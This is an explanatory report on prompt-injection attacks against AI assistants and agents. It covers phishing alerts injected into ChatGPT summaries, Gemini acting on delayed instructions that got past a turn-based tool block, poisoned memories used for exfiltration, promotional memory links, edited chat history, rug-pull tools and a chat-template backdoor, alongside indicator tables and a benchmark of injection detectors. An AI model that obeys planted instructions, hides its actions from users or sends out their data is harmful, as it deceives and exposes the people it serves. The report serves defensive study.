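On May 29, 2026, the security company Permiso published tests of a similar attack that did not require the attacker to have an account in the victim's workplace. As Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes, the researchers added instructions to a project's README on GitHub, opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarize it. ChatGPT wrote a real summary of the project, followed by a false security alert saying that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link to click. Nothing indicated that the alert came from the page. The same method worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted.

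The real summary made the false notice more believable. Unlike in many of the attacks Lee and colleagues tested, the user got what she asked for, and the notice below it was about the product she was using.

Permiso also tested two variants with images. In one, ChatGPT displayed a QR code instead of the link. A user who scans it opens the attacker's page on her phone, where her computer's protections, such as link previews and blocklists, do not apply. In the other, ChatGPT's page automatically loaded an image through a link-shortening service, which gave the attacker the user's IP address and browser type, and the exact time the image loaded. This could confirm that a particular person had summarized a particular page.

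The image variant was less serious than the Slack AI theft. Permiso's first report to OpenAI mentioned data exfiltration, but the published tests sent out only connection data, not the contents of a chat. Permiso gives no success rate or number of attempts, so its account shows that the attack worked but not how reliably. *ChatGPhish* (2026), an article by the software vendor CloudEagle, says that the news site The Register reproduced the behavior on the day of publication. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. The user still has to click the link or scan the code.

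Permiso reported the problem on April 29 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies. OpenAI answered the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on May 1, which was first classified as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that OpenAI already knew of the issue. Permiso asked for further discussion on May 7. Its timeline ends with publication three weeks later and doesn't mention a fix. Permiso stresses that Firefox was not at fault, because the browser only passed the page's text to ChatGPT.

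### How often people check sources

Links and citations protect only users who look at them. The best evidence on what users do comes from Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the results. Users clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of their visits to these pages. They also clicked ordinary search results less often when a summary was present (8% of visits against 15%) and were more likely to end their browsing session (26% against 16%).

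The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues collected the result pages in April, after the browsing happened, so some summaries may have changed. They also recorded at most three sources per summary and would have missed clicks on others. Neither problem is likely to turn 1% into a large share. More importantly, many searches are for trivial facts, and people may check more carefully before they transfer money.

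People report clicking far more often than the browsing data shows. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers to their searches said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said sometimes. The survey counts people and the browsing data counts visits, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, if a third of users really clicked often, the logs should contain much more than one click per hundred visits.

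Survey estimates of how often chatbot users click through to sources vary with the question and with who answers it. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives only 4%, but this is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, including the many who don't use chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. A publishers' association commissioned that survey, and publishers lose income when people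 don't click.

Even people whose task is to judge an answer rarely open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, but did not mention references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of students hovering over and clicking references, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants with less accurate references. This was a small preliminary study, and students may have read references without hovering over them.

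Professional reviewers are not much more careful. In the *GhostCite* survey, 23 of 30 reviewers of academic papers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of 94 authors, 39 copied citation entries without checking them. People have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, so these figures are more likely too low than too high.

Users who don't check an answer's sources may be put off partly by the amount of work. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines and found that those with citations in the text had nine on average. Reading nine sources would take longer than the search the user wanted to avoid.

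Checking citations does seem to matter when people do it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) gave some participants chatbot answers with randomly chosen citations, which resemble MITRE's wrong-source variant. When participants checked these citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73, not a statistically significant difference). But participants checked a citation in only 193 cases, and those who checked may have been more skeptical from the start. The experiment also can't show whether checking would help against a source the attacker wrote, since that source would support the answer.

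### What each remedy leaves open

An application that refuses to load remote images stops the Bard attack and both of Permiso's image variants, even if the user isn't paying attention. This is the strongest available defense because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. It also blocks images in legitimate answers, so companies may prefer to allow images only from approved sites. Permiso's tests show how a list of approved sites can fail. The QR code was stored on Amazon's cloud storage service, which many legitimate sites also use, and the tracking image went through a link shortener. Approving either service would have let the attack through. Blocking images has no effect on links or false statements in the text.

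Showing the full address of every link would have helped the Slack AI victim, who could have seen her key in the address without hovering. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, hovering was always more common than clicking, but most participants did neither, so an address that is always visible should reach more people than one that appears only on hover. However, a link shortener hides the final destination, a QR code shows no readable address, and an image sends its request before the user can read anything. The application could also block any address containing text from the user's private documents, though an attacker might avoid this by having the model encode the data.

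Permiso recommends clearly separating retrieved content from the assistant's own output. A label such as "from the web page" beside the false alert would have shown the user that OpenAI had not written it. Software could add this label if the model copied the page's text closely, as it did in Permiso's tests, but not if the model reworded the text and mixed it with its own. A cruder version avoids this problem by marking the whole summary as third-party content and disabling its links. Genuine account notices could then appear only in a part of the screen that the model can't write to. Users would still have to know this rule, and labels can backfire, as security warnings did in the study by Li and colleagues. Labels also do little against false information in a document that the user asked about. The manager believes the new bank details because she knows they come from the supplier's document.

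If software attaches the citations, the model can't invent a source or leave one out, because the application can list every document it placed in the context. In the Slack AI case, that list would have included the attacker's public channel. This would also help against False RAG Entry Injection, because the software would cite the real file and not the made-up document inside it.

But a complete list of documents doesn't show which one supports which sentence, so a wrong source can still go unnoticed unless another program compares each claim with the cited passage. The list may also be longer than the nine citations that people already ignore. And software will still cite a source correctly if the attacker wrote it. In Zenity's exercise, an accurate reference to the attacker's email would have made the false account number look more reliable. The employee's best protection would have been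 to call the company at a number she already had.

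## Hiding over time through delay, memory and edited history

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer will usually check its sources. Suppose the manager has her assistant summarize the supplier's document in March, and a line in it makes the assistant save a preference for that supplier. In May she asks which supplier to use for a new order. The assistant recommends the same supplier and cites real, accurate pages. She could check every citation and still not find the cause, because it is in a document she last opened two months earlier.

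The delay hides both the instruction and its effect. In March, nothing odd happens that would make the manager examine the document. In May, she may find the recommendation odd, but nothing on her screen connects it to the document.

Three ATLAS techniques under Defense Evasion create such a gap or hide what happened before it: delayed instructions, edited chat history, and malicious updates to components that people already trust. ATLAS lists memory poisoning, the attack used on the manager, under Persistence.

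### Instructions that wait for a later message

In Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), the attacker plants text instructing the model to act when a later event occurs, such as the user's next message or the appearance of a certain word. According to MITRE, attackers do this to avoid detection or to get around a particular safeguard. Some agents block certain tools or private data during any turn when untrusted content is in the context. A *turn* is one user message and everything the assistant does in response.

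In February 2024, a researcher at the security blog Embrace the Red bypassed such a safeguard in Google's Gemini (case study AML.CS0038). The researcher placed the instruction in the body of a long email to the victim, and the attack then took two turns.

| Turn | What the user does | What the model receives | Tools that reach private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | She asks Gemini about the email | Her request and the email, including the planted instruction | Blocked, because untrusted content has just arrived |
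| Second | She sends another message | Her new message and the earlier conversation | Available, because nothing untrusted arrived in this turn |

In the second turn, Gemini used its Workspace Extension, which gives it access to the user's Google files, to find a private document and copy its text into the conversation. The researcher had defeated the safeguard, but MITRE's record of the exercise ends there, with no step in which the text reaches an attacker.

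The safeguard failed because it depended on when the untrusted content arrived, whereas a model responds to everything in its context. A filter that examines one turn at a time has the same weakness. The first turn may contain an instruction but no harmful action, and the action in the second turn directly follows a message from the user, as a legitimate action would.

Delayed instructions still worked against Gemini-powered assistants in August 2025, when the security company SafeBreach put them in the titles of calendar invitations (AML.CS0063). The victim asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title, and an ordinary reply later in the conversation triggered the instruction. SafeBreach used this to delete calendar entries, send out email data, stream video from the victim's phone to a Zoom meeting, and control windows and boilers in connected homes.

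A user would notice many of these effects. But if her boiler starts just after she replies to her assistant, she is more likely to blame her reply or a faulty boiler than a calendar entry. The attacker may not need to hide the entry's title, since few people would look there for the cause.

One remedy is to restrict tools for as long as untrusted content stays in the context. In mitigation AML.M0030, MITRE recommends that applications consider blocking automatic tool use or asking the user to confirm it once such content has entered. For actions with serious consequences, it suggests always asking. A restriction that lasted beyond the first turn would have stopped Gemini from opening the private document on its own. MITRE provides no measurements of how many attacks these measures stop or how often they interrupt legitimate work.

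Confirmation requests could be frequent, because an assistant that reads email and web pages has untrusted content in almost every conversation. Frequent requests lead to the approval fatigue described earlier. A designer could reduce the number by restricting only tools that send or change something, but that would not have protected the Gemini user, because the tool in that exercise only read a file.

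The application also has to determine when the untrusted content has left the context. Some applications shorten a long conversation by replacing its older parts with a summary, which might remove the email but keep its instruction in the model's own words. To be safe, the application would have to apply the restriction to the summary too. Starting a new conversation gives the user a clean context, unless the assistant has saved something to memory.

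Under Thread (AML.T0080.001), MITRE describes an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one person's malicious message can influence how the agent later responds to everyone else. A colleague who joins the channel a week later may get a distorted answer without having read the message. MITRE adds that such instructions can last longer as models accept longer contexts.

### False memories

Many assistants save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and add them to the context of later conversations. Users can create these memories by asking in an ordinary message, so an attacker can plant text containing the same kind of request. ATLAS lists this as Memory (AML.T0080.000), a sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning.

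Embrace the Red demonstrated this against ChatGPT, also in February 2024 (AML.CS0040). The researcher hid an instruction in the header of a Google document and shared the document with the victim. When the victim referred to it in a chat, ChatGPT read the instruction and saved a list of false facts. These facts then became part of the victim's later chats, including ones unrelated to the document.

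The victim could not see the instruction, but the chat window showed that ChatGPT had saved a memory. MITRE therefore records the invisible text as Defense Evasion and the false memory as Persistence. A user who had only asked about a document might have wondered why the assistant was saving anything, and could have opened her list of memories to find out.

The announcement appeared only once, though, so a user who missed it would get no such hint when a false fact affected an answer weeks later.

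Deleting the false facts would not have ended the attack either, because the document still contained the instruction. Referring to the document again could restore the false facts, and anyone else with access to it could get them too. MITRE notes that this makes the source of such memories hard to trace and remove.

In a later case against ChatGPT (AML.CS0066), researchers planted instructions in its memory instead of false facts. The instructions were to retain sensitive information from conversations and carry out the attacker's tasks in later ones. ChatGPT collected content from the victim's mailbox and sent it out by opening web addresses the researchers controlled. It also gathered the email addresses of other potential victims.

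The requests to those addresses came from OpenAI's computers, not from the victim's computer or her employer's network. A company that monitors only its own network would not have connected the theft to the email that started it. To do that, it would need records from the assistant.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Businesses have also tried to plant memories. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026) describes 60 days of research on links to AI assistants in email traffic. The researchers found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotion. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

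These companies put the prompt in a link rather than in hidden document text, typically behind a button that offered an AI summary of the page. Many assistants accept links that fill in the user's message. When the user clicked, her assistant opened with a prompt that asked it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive prompts contained a full advertisement, including product features, for the assistant to remember.

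The user could have read the prompt by hovering over the button, which showed the full address, or by looking at the assistant's input field after the click. But someone who clicks a summary button wants a summary, and may have forgotten the click by the time the assistant recommends the company. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which also persists without the user's knowing consent.

The prompt, including its request to save a memory, also reaches the model as the user's own message. A safeguard that restricts tools after the assistant reads an email or web page therefore might not apply. To close this gap, a product would have to treat text supplied by a link as untrusted until the user has read and sent it herself.

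Microsoft counted attempts, not clicks, saved memories or changed recommendations. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behavior others had reported. Its main example uses an invented company and describes a finance chief who clicks such a button and weeks later spends millions on a cloud provider. The post documents no real purchase caused by a planted memory.

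The count of 31 companies could also be too low. It is based on links in email traffic, so it would miss website buttons whose links nobody shared by email. Microsoft also found free tools that let website owners add such buttons easily, so the practice plausibly extends well beyond those 31 companies.

Even a successful attempt might have little effect, since a model could save the preference and still recommend a competitor. The risk is greater when a trusted site contains text written by strangers. Microsoft warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may also trust its comments and forums, where anyone can plant an instruction.

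In ATLAS terms, Microsoft classifies the practice under Execution and Persistence. It does not include Defense Evasion, although it describes the manipulation as invisible.

### Tracing and undoing a planted memory

Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they do not recognize, and clear the list from time to time. This works for a memory that names an unfamiliar company, but less well for a plausible false fact, such as a slightly wrong delivery deadline, which users may mistake for something they told the assistant.

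Users are also advised to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references, which may reveal the saved preference. However, the same model writes the explanation with the planted memory still in its context, so it could defend the recommendation with real references and never mention the memory. Opening the list of memories is more reliable because the application displays it directly.

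MITRE's mitigation AML.M0031, Memory Hardening, advises the people who build and run assistants to control who can change memories, limit their size and how often they change, record where each one came from, keep earlier versions, and monitor for unusual changes. MITRE names several open-source tools that implement parts of this but reports no tests of how well they work. The ChatGPT exercise and the commercial links suggest where each measure would help.

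Access controls would offer little protection in either case, because they prevent one user or agent from changing another's memories. Here the change came from the victim's own session. The assistant had permission to save memories for her, and the attacker only had to influence what it saved.

A notice can help more, depending on its form. ChatGPT's 2024 notice appeared after the memory had changed. A product could show the exact text of the proposed memory, name the document that was open, and save nothing until the user agrees. Such a request would resemble the warnings that worked in the study by Li and colleagues, and a single sentence about the user's own preferences is easier to check than a computer command. Users might also read these requests more closely because assistants save memories less often than they use tools, but this is a guess, since the approval studies described earlier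 tested only commands and everyday actions.

A notice when the assistant uses a memory would address the delay more directly. If the May recommendation included a note that the assistant had used a preference saved in March, the manager could start by checking that preference. Software can list the memories it placed in the context, but it can't determine which of them affected the answer. If the application adds every memory to every conversation, the list will always be the same and people will stop reading it.

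Recording a memory's origin, or *provenance*, helps an investigator find the cause. In the manager's case, the record would show the date, the conversation and the supplier's document. The investigator could then check which other memories came from conversations involving that document and which colleagues had opened it.

Such a record can still be ambiguous if the user had several documents open, because software can list them all but can't determine which one prompted the memory. With the commercial links, the prompt arrived as the user's message, so a simple record would list her as the source. To show where the prompt came from, the record would have to include the link that filled it in.

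An operator who has kept earlier versions of the memory can restore the one from before the attack. This *rollback* is quick, but it also removes legitimate memories the user has added since, so the operator needs to know when the attack happened. If nobody notices for months, the oldest saved version may already contain the false memory. Rollback does not undo emails the assistant has sent or purchases the user has made. It also leaves the original document in place, and the false memory may return unless the operator deals with the document first.

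Monitoring for unusual changes would work better against the ChatGPT exercise than against the commercial links. Several false facts saved in one conversation might trigger an alert, but one sentence about a trusted source looks like any other preference. Reviewing the content of memories would work better against the links, for instance by holding back any instruction to favor a company.

A stricter product could refuse to save memories while untrusted content is in the context. That would have stopped the attack through the shared document, but it would also block legitimate memories. Users often state a lasting preference while working on a document, such as how they want summaries formatted, and they would have to repeat it in a new conversation.

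These measures protect only what the product treats as memory. In February 2026, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make OpenClaw run a script that added instructions to its future system prompts (AML.CS0051). A list of saved facts would not necessarily include these instructions, so the operator would also have to protect the files from which the agent builds its system prompt.

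### Edited chat history

The manager might scroll back through her old chats to find the cause of a strange recommendation. An attacker can make this harder by editing or deleting messages, or by creating new conversations. ATLAS calls this technique Manipulate User LLM Chat History (AML.T0092). According to MITRE, an attacker may use it to hide a lasting change to the assistant's behavior or attempts to find out private information about the user.

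This takes far more access than planting text in a document, because the attacker needs direct access to the victim's chat window or her *authentication tokens*, the credentials that keep her logged in. In the exercise behind case study AML.CS0036, Lumia Security extracted such tokens from the computer's working memory, where the desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot kept them. This memory is separate from an assistant's saved memories. With a token, an attacker could pose as the user, read her conversations, add prompts and change her history.

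None of the three companies treated the reported behavior as a flaw it had to fix. Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attack was local, meaning it took place on the victim's own computer. Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross a security boundary, and OpenAI considered the patch Microsoft's job. Their position is understandable, since an attacker who can read another program's working memory can often steal files and passwords too. But removing the malicious program from the computer does not remove a false memory or an altered conversation from the user's account, so the damage to the assistant can outlast the break-in.

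An attacker may not need to break into the computer if the owner has left the assistant exposed. In January 2026, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control interfaces for ClawdBot, now OpenClaw, on the public internet, some of which required no login (AML.CS0048). He said an attacker with this access could, among other things, manipulate the user's chat history.

An attacker can sometimes hide a prompt without deleting anything. MITRE notes that many chat programs, especially on desktops, load a conversation's history only when the user opens the conversation. If an attacker adds a prompt while the conversation is already open, the service receives it but the user's window does not show it. The assistant's next answer may then reflect an instruction that is missing from the user's screen. Closing and reopening the conversation, or opening it on another device, may reveal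 the prompt.

That check fails if the attacker has also deleted the prompt from the user's account. The company that runs the service may still have a record of it, because its computers had to process the prompt to produce an answer. If that record contradicts what the user sees, it would usually be the better evidence, unless the stolen token also lets the attacker change it. Ordinary users can't inspect the company's records, so they depend on how long it keeps them and whether it will search them. Even if the company finds the prompt, it may look like the user's own, because it was sent with her valid token.

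MITRE rates the technique Demonstrated. In a related real case, an unknown attacker used malware called SesameOp for espionage in 2025 (AML.CS0042). The malware received its commands through an OpenAI service and deleted the messages afterward. Those messages belonged to the attacker, so this was not an edited user history, but it shows that attackers erase their traces from AI services.

### Trusted components that change later

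A tool can also turn malicious long after the user has stopped thinking about it. In the rug pull described earlier (AML.T0109), a review before installation finds nothing wrong because the tool is not yet malicious. After the malicious update, the user gives the same instruction to the same tool and gets the same confirmation.

The publisher of the fake Postmark email tool waited until the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week before adding code that secretly copied every email (AML.CS0053). A careful reviewer would have been right to approve any earlier version.

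*Pinning* a version means keeping the software on one exact release until someone deliberately changes it. An organization that had reviewed and pinned an early version of the Postmark tool would not have received the malicious one. MITRE also recommends verifying a component's cryptographic checksum, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file (AML.M0014). A matching checksum shows that the installed file is the one the organization reviewed. A digital signature is less useful here because it shows who published an update, and in a rug pull the original publisher is the attacker.

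Pinning also blocks security fixes until the organization reviews a newer version. If the pinned release is malicious, pinning can preserve the attack.

Delaying updates is a trade-off, and two incidents from 2025 suggest how long a delay might help. The malicious Postmark release was entered in a public vulnerability database about nine days after it came out. In July, an outsider slipped code into Amazon Q Developer's extension for a popular code editor, intending to make an AI agent delete users' files and cloud data (AML.CS0047). Amazon released the altered version on July 17 and had withdrawn it by July 25. A programming error kept the code from running. Because Amazon had not planned the attack, this was a compromised update rather than a rug pull.

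An organization that waited two weeks before installing any update would have avoided both releases. Two cases are too few to establish a safe waiting period, and waiting works only if others install the update first and someone detects the problem. Waiting also gives attackers two more weeks to exploit any flaw that a legitimate update fixes.

Neither waiting nor pinning protects against a component that was malicious from the start but stayed inactive. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe built such a component by altering the template that turns a conversation into input for a model (AML.CS0064). The template came packaged with the model file and did nothing unusual until a trigger appeared. An organization that tested the model without the trigger would approve it, pin it and keep the backdoor. A reviewer would have to read the template to find the backdoor.

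Pinning also has limited use for tools that run on someone else's computer. The user's application can store a copy of the tool's definition and raise an alarm if it changes, which would expose a new instruction in the tool's description. But the operator can change the code behind the definition at any time, and the application has no copy of that code to compare. The user then has to limit what data the tool receives and check its effects elsewhere, as with the email logs in the Postmark case.

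## From technique to observable indicator

ATLAS lists attackers' techniques, but a defender sees only records, such as an email log or a list of tool calls, and has to infer the attack from them. For example, a Postmark user's email logs could show an extra recipient, but not that a rug pull had added it. An *indicator* is anything recorded or measurable that is evidence of an attack.

Several techniques can produce the same indicator. An email the user never requested might result from hidden text in a document, a planted memory, a poisoned tool definition or an ordinary mistake by the agent. One technique can also leave several kinds of evidence. LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) covers white text, invisible characters and encoded instructions, and a check for one may miss the others. Knowing that attackers hide prompts is therefore not enough for a security team to decide which records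 to keep or what to search for in them.

### What D3FEND adds

MITRE's D3FEND catalogue is designed to fill this gap by linking attack techniques to *digital artifacts*, such as files or network traffic, and listing defenses that work on the same artifacts. According to MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* (2026), D3FEND has included ATLAS techniques since December 2025, and MITRE updated them to ATLAS version 2026.06 in July 2026. The July release notes mention new artifact links for attacks on spacecraft but none for ATLAS.

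The two MITRE D3FEND pages mentioned earlier, on LLM Prompt Obfuscation and LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, still listed no artifacts in August 2026. The same was true of the pages on LLM Prompt Injection, AI Agent Context Poisoning and Memory. The page on indirect prompt injection still listed none after a website update on September 23. For these techniques, D3FEND gives security teams only a definition that is also available in ATLAS.

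MITRE offers much more detection guidance for attacks on ordinary computer networks than for attacks on AI assistants. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, has 703 detection strategies and 1,770 more specific analytics for 706 techniques and sub-techniques. It also lists 106 kinds of data to collect, such as records of new processes and logins. One likely reason is that operating systems have long recorded such events in standard ways, while AI assistants have no common log format.

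### Indicators and where to find them

Without an official mapping, defenders can derive indicators from how each technique works. The table lists such indicators for the main ways of hiding an attack from the user. Its last column describes an attack that each indicator would miss.

| Observable | ATLAS technique | Where to find it | Innocent causes | What a miss looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
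| The model received text that the page did not display | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | Extracted text and a rendering of the same document | Comments, image descriptions, templates | The instruction is in readable text that nobody read |
| The agent made a tool call the user did not request | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), among others | User's request and tool calls | Necessary intermediate steps, agent errors | The user requested the call, but the attacker chose the recipient |
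| The answer omits a consequential action | No exact entry; closest is AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Tool calls and displayed answer | Short answers, routine steps | The attacker slanted the answer and needed no action |
| The answer omits a retrieved source or cites one the application never retrieved | Citations (AML.T0067.000) | Retrieval log and displayed answer | Irrelevant search results, invented citations | The citation is accurate, but the attacker wrote the source |
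| The browser contacted an unfamiliar host | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Raw answer and network log | New suppliers, image services | The data went through a well-known service |
| The assistant saved a memory after reading outside content | Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Memory log and list of open documents | The user stated a preference while reading | A link supplied the user's message, so the log lists her as the source |
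| An action follows an instruction from an earlier turn | Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094) | Full conversation in order | Normal follow-up work | The operator kept only the turn with the action |
| The user's chat history differs from the server's records | Manipulate User LLM Chat History (AML.T0092) | Chat history and the provider's records | Deleted messages, slow synchronization | The attacker changed both, or the provider deleted its copy |
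| A tool's definition differs from the approved one | Tool poisoning (AML.T0110.000) or a rug pull (AML.T0109) | Saved definition or its checksum | Ordinary updates | The code changed, but the definition stayed the same |
| A service recorded more than the tool call contained | Tool poisoning (AML.T0110.001) | Tool call and, for example, the mail server's log | Automatic archiving or forwarding | The tool sent the data through another service |

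Most of these checks compare two records, so the operator must be able to match them. Tool calls, answers and network requests from the same session need a shared identifier and accurate timestamps. To compare displayed text with extracted text, the operator also needs the version of the document that the model received. A web page may change within hours, so the application has to save a copy when it reads the page.

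Invisible tag characters are easier to check for because a single record contains the evidence. trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature* recommends checking for them at the gateway through which an application sends text to a model, and again when documents enter a RAG store. A filter can allow the three fixed sequences that form the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, and report any other tag characters.

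Changes to tool definitions are easy to detect but harder to judge, because legitimate updates also cause them, so someone has to read each new version.

### Comparing actions with the request and the answer

A defender can combine the checks for unrequested and undisclosed actions into one rule: from the consequential actions in the log, remove those the user requested and those the answer disclosed, then examine the rest. An action is consequential if it sends, changes, deletes, buys or saves something. If *C* is the set of consequential actions, *R* the requested ones and *D* the disclosed ones, the defender examines

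*C* \ (*R* ∪ *D*).

Unlike the judge that Lee and colleagues used to measure covert success, the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal.

Suppose the manager tells her assistant to summarize the supplier's proposal, put the deadline in her calendar and tell everyone involved. The assistant replies with the summary and says it has added the deadline, emailed her two colleagues and saved her preference for this supplier. The session's trace contains six actions.

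| Logged action | Consequential? | Requested? | Disclosed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the proposal | No | Yes | Yes | Ignore |
| Adds the deadline to her calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Emails the deadline to two colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Emails the deadline to the supplier's sales office | Yes | Unclear | No | Depends on the meaning of "everyone involved" |
| Emails the budget file to an address in the proposal | Yes | No | No | Examine |
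| Saves a preference for the supplier | Yes | No | Yes | Remove |

The rule finds the budget email. It excludes the saved preference, even if an instruction in the proposal caused it, because the answer disclosed it. The rule is meant to find concealed actions, so a defender who wants to find every attack should also keep a list of actions that were disclosed but never requested.

The email to the sales office shows why "requested" is hard to judge. The supplier is arguably involved, and telling it its own deadline does no harm, so a strict reading of the request would produce a false alarm. But a loose reading would let an attacker add his own address to the list of people involved.

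The defender also has to compare the details of each action, not just its type, with the user's request. If the assistant had attached the budget file to the email about the deadline, the user would have requested the email but not the attachment. MITRE describes a similar exercise by the security company Invariant Labs (AML.CS0054), in which a poisoned tool definition instructed an agent to read files containing credentials and put their contents into one of the tool's inputs. Checking only whether the user wanted the agent to use that tool would not have revealed the problem.

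Liang, Hu and colleagues give an even harder example in *SIEVE*. A user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the document with the payment details also contains a planted instruction to send a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use a tool the user authorized, and both account numbers come from the document the agent needs for the task, so neither the tool nor the source distinguishes the malicious payment from the legitimate one.

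Their defense checks actions before they run. It first uses the user's request to plan the expected tool calls and where each input should come from. If the user asked to transfer $50, for example, the amount has to be 50. Ordinary code approves any action that matches the plan exactly. Other actions get a score based mainly on a language model's judgment of whether they are necessary for the task. The system approves actions with high scores, blocks those with low scores and asks the user about the rest. It also logs the scores, so an investigator can later find the borderline decisions.

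With this defense, attacks succeeded in 0.34% of runs on AgentDojo, where the user typically specifies the action, and in 5.94% on AgentLure, where the agent has to work out the action from what it reads. The two tests used different models and attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with vague requests being harder to protect. A program answered the confirmation requests in place of a user, and real people might approve more of the malicious actions, as the approval studies described earlier suggest.

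"Disclosed" can be just as ambiguous. If the assistant had said in its answer only that it had told everyone involved, a defender would have to decide whether that counted as disclosing the email it had sent to the sales office.

### Why most alerts may be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers compromise 100 of an organization's 1,000,000 sessions. A detector flags 90% of the compromised sessions (its *recall*) and 1% of the harmless ones (its *false-alarm rate*). It therefore raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false alarms.

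| | Sessions | Alerts from one detector | Alerts if two independent detectors must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | | 0.9% | 45% |

If *p* is the share of compromised sessions, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At five minutes per alert, reviewing one detector's alerts would take about 840 hours. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce this to about 15 hours but raise missed compromises from 10 to 19. The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. With only 10 compromised sessions, requiring agreement would leave about 8 real alerts and 100 false ones.

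The calculation for two detectors assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful. If the manager asks her assistant to register her for a trade fair, it might open an unfamiliar website and email the organizers, which could set off the checks for both unfamiliar hosts and unrequested actions. Two text detectors with similar training data might also wrongly flag the same marketing email. If 20% of one detector's false alarms also set off the other, about 2,000 false alerts would remain, and only about 4% of alerts would be real.

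Two text detectors can also miss the same attack, because an instruction reworded to get past one may get past the other. A check of a document's wording and a check of later network requests probably make the same mistakes less often. An organization can measure how often both checks raise false alarms on the same session by running them on sessions it knows to be harmless.

A detector's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool output or per session. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs and its errors are independent, nearly 10% of harmless sessions with ten outputs each would produce a false alarm.

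### How detectors perform on tool outputs

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from tools. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. These runs used no language model and no attack, so their outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls and labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. A third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code advice with planted instructions.

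The table shows seven of the detectors. The false-alarm figures are for each detector's default setting. The detection figures are for a threshold adjusted so that the detector flags 1% of the harmless items in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
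| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would choose PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo at the same false-alarm rate. Liu cites a 2025 evaluation in which Mozilla.ai tested nine detectors on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

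PIGuard's training data explains its high score. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attack strings that Liu used for the main test. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs with instructions that were not in its training data. Training on an instruction's wording did not help when the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attack text copied from the three tests in the training data examined.

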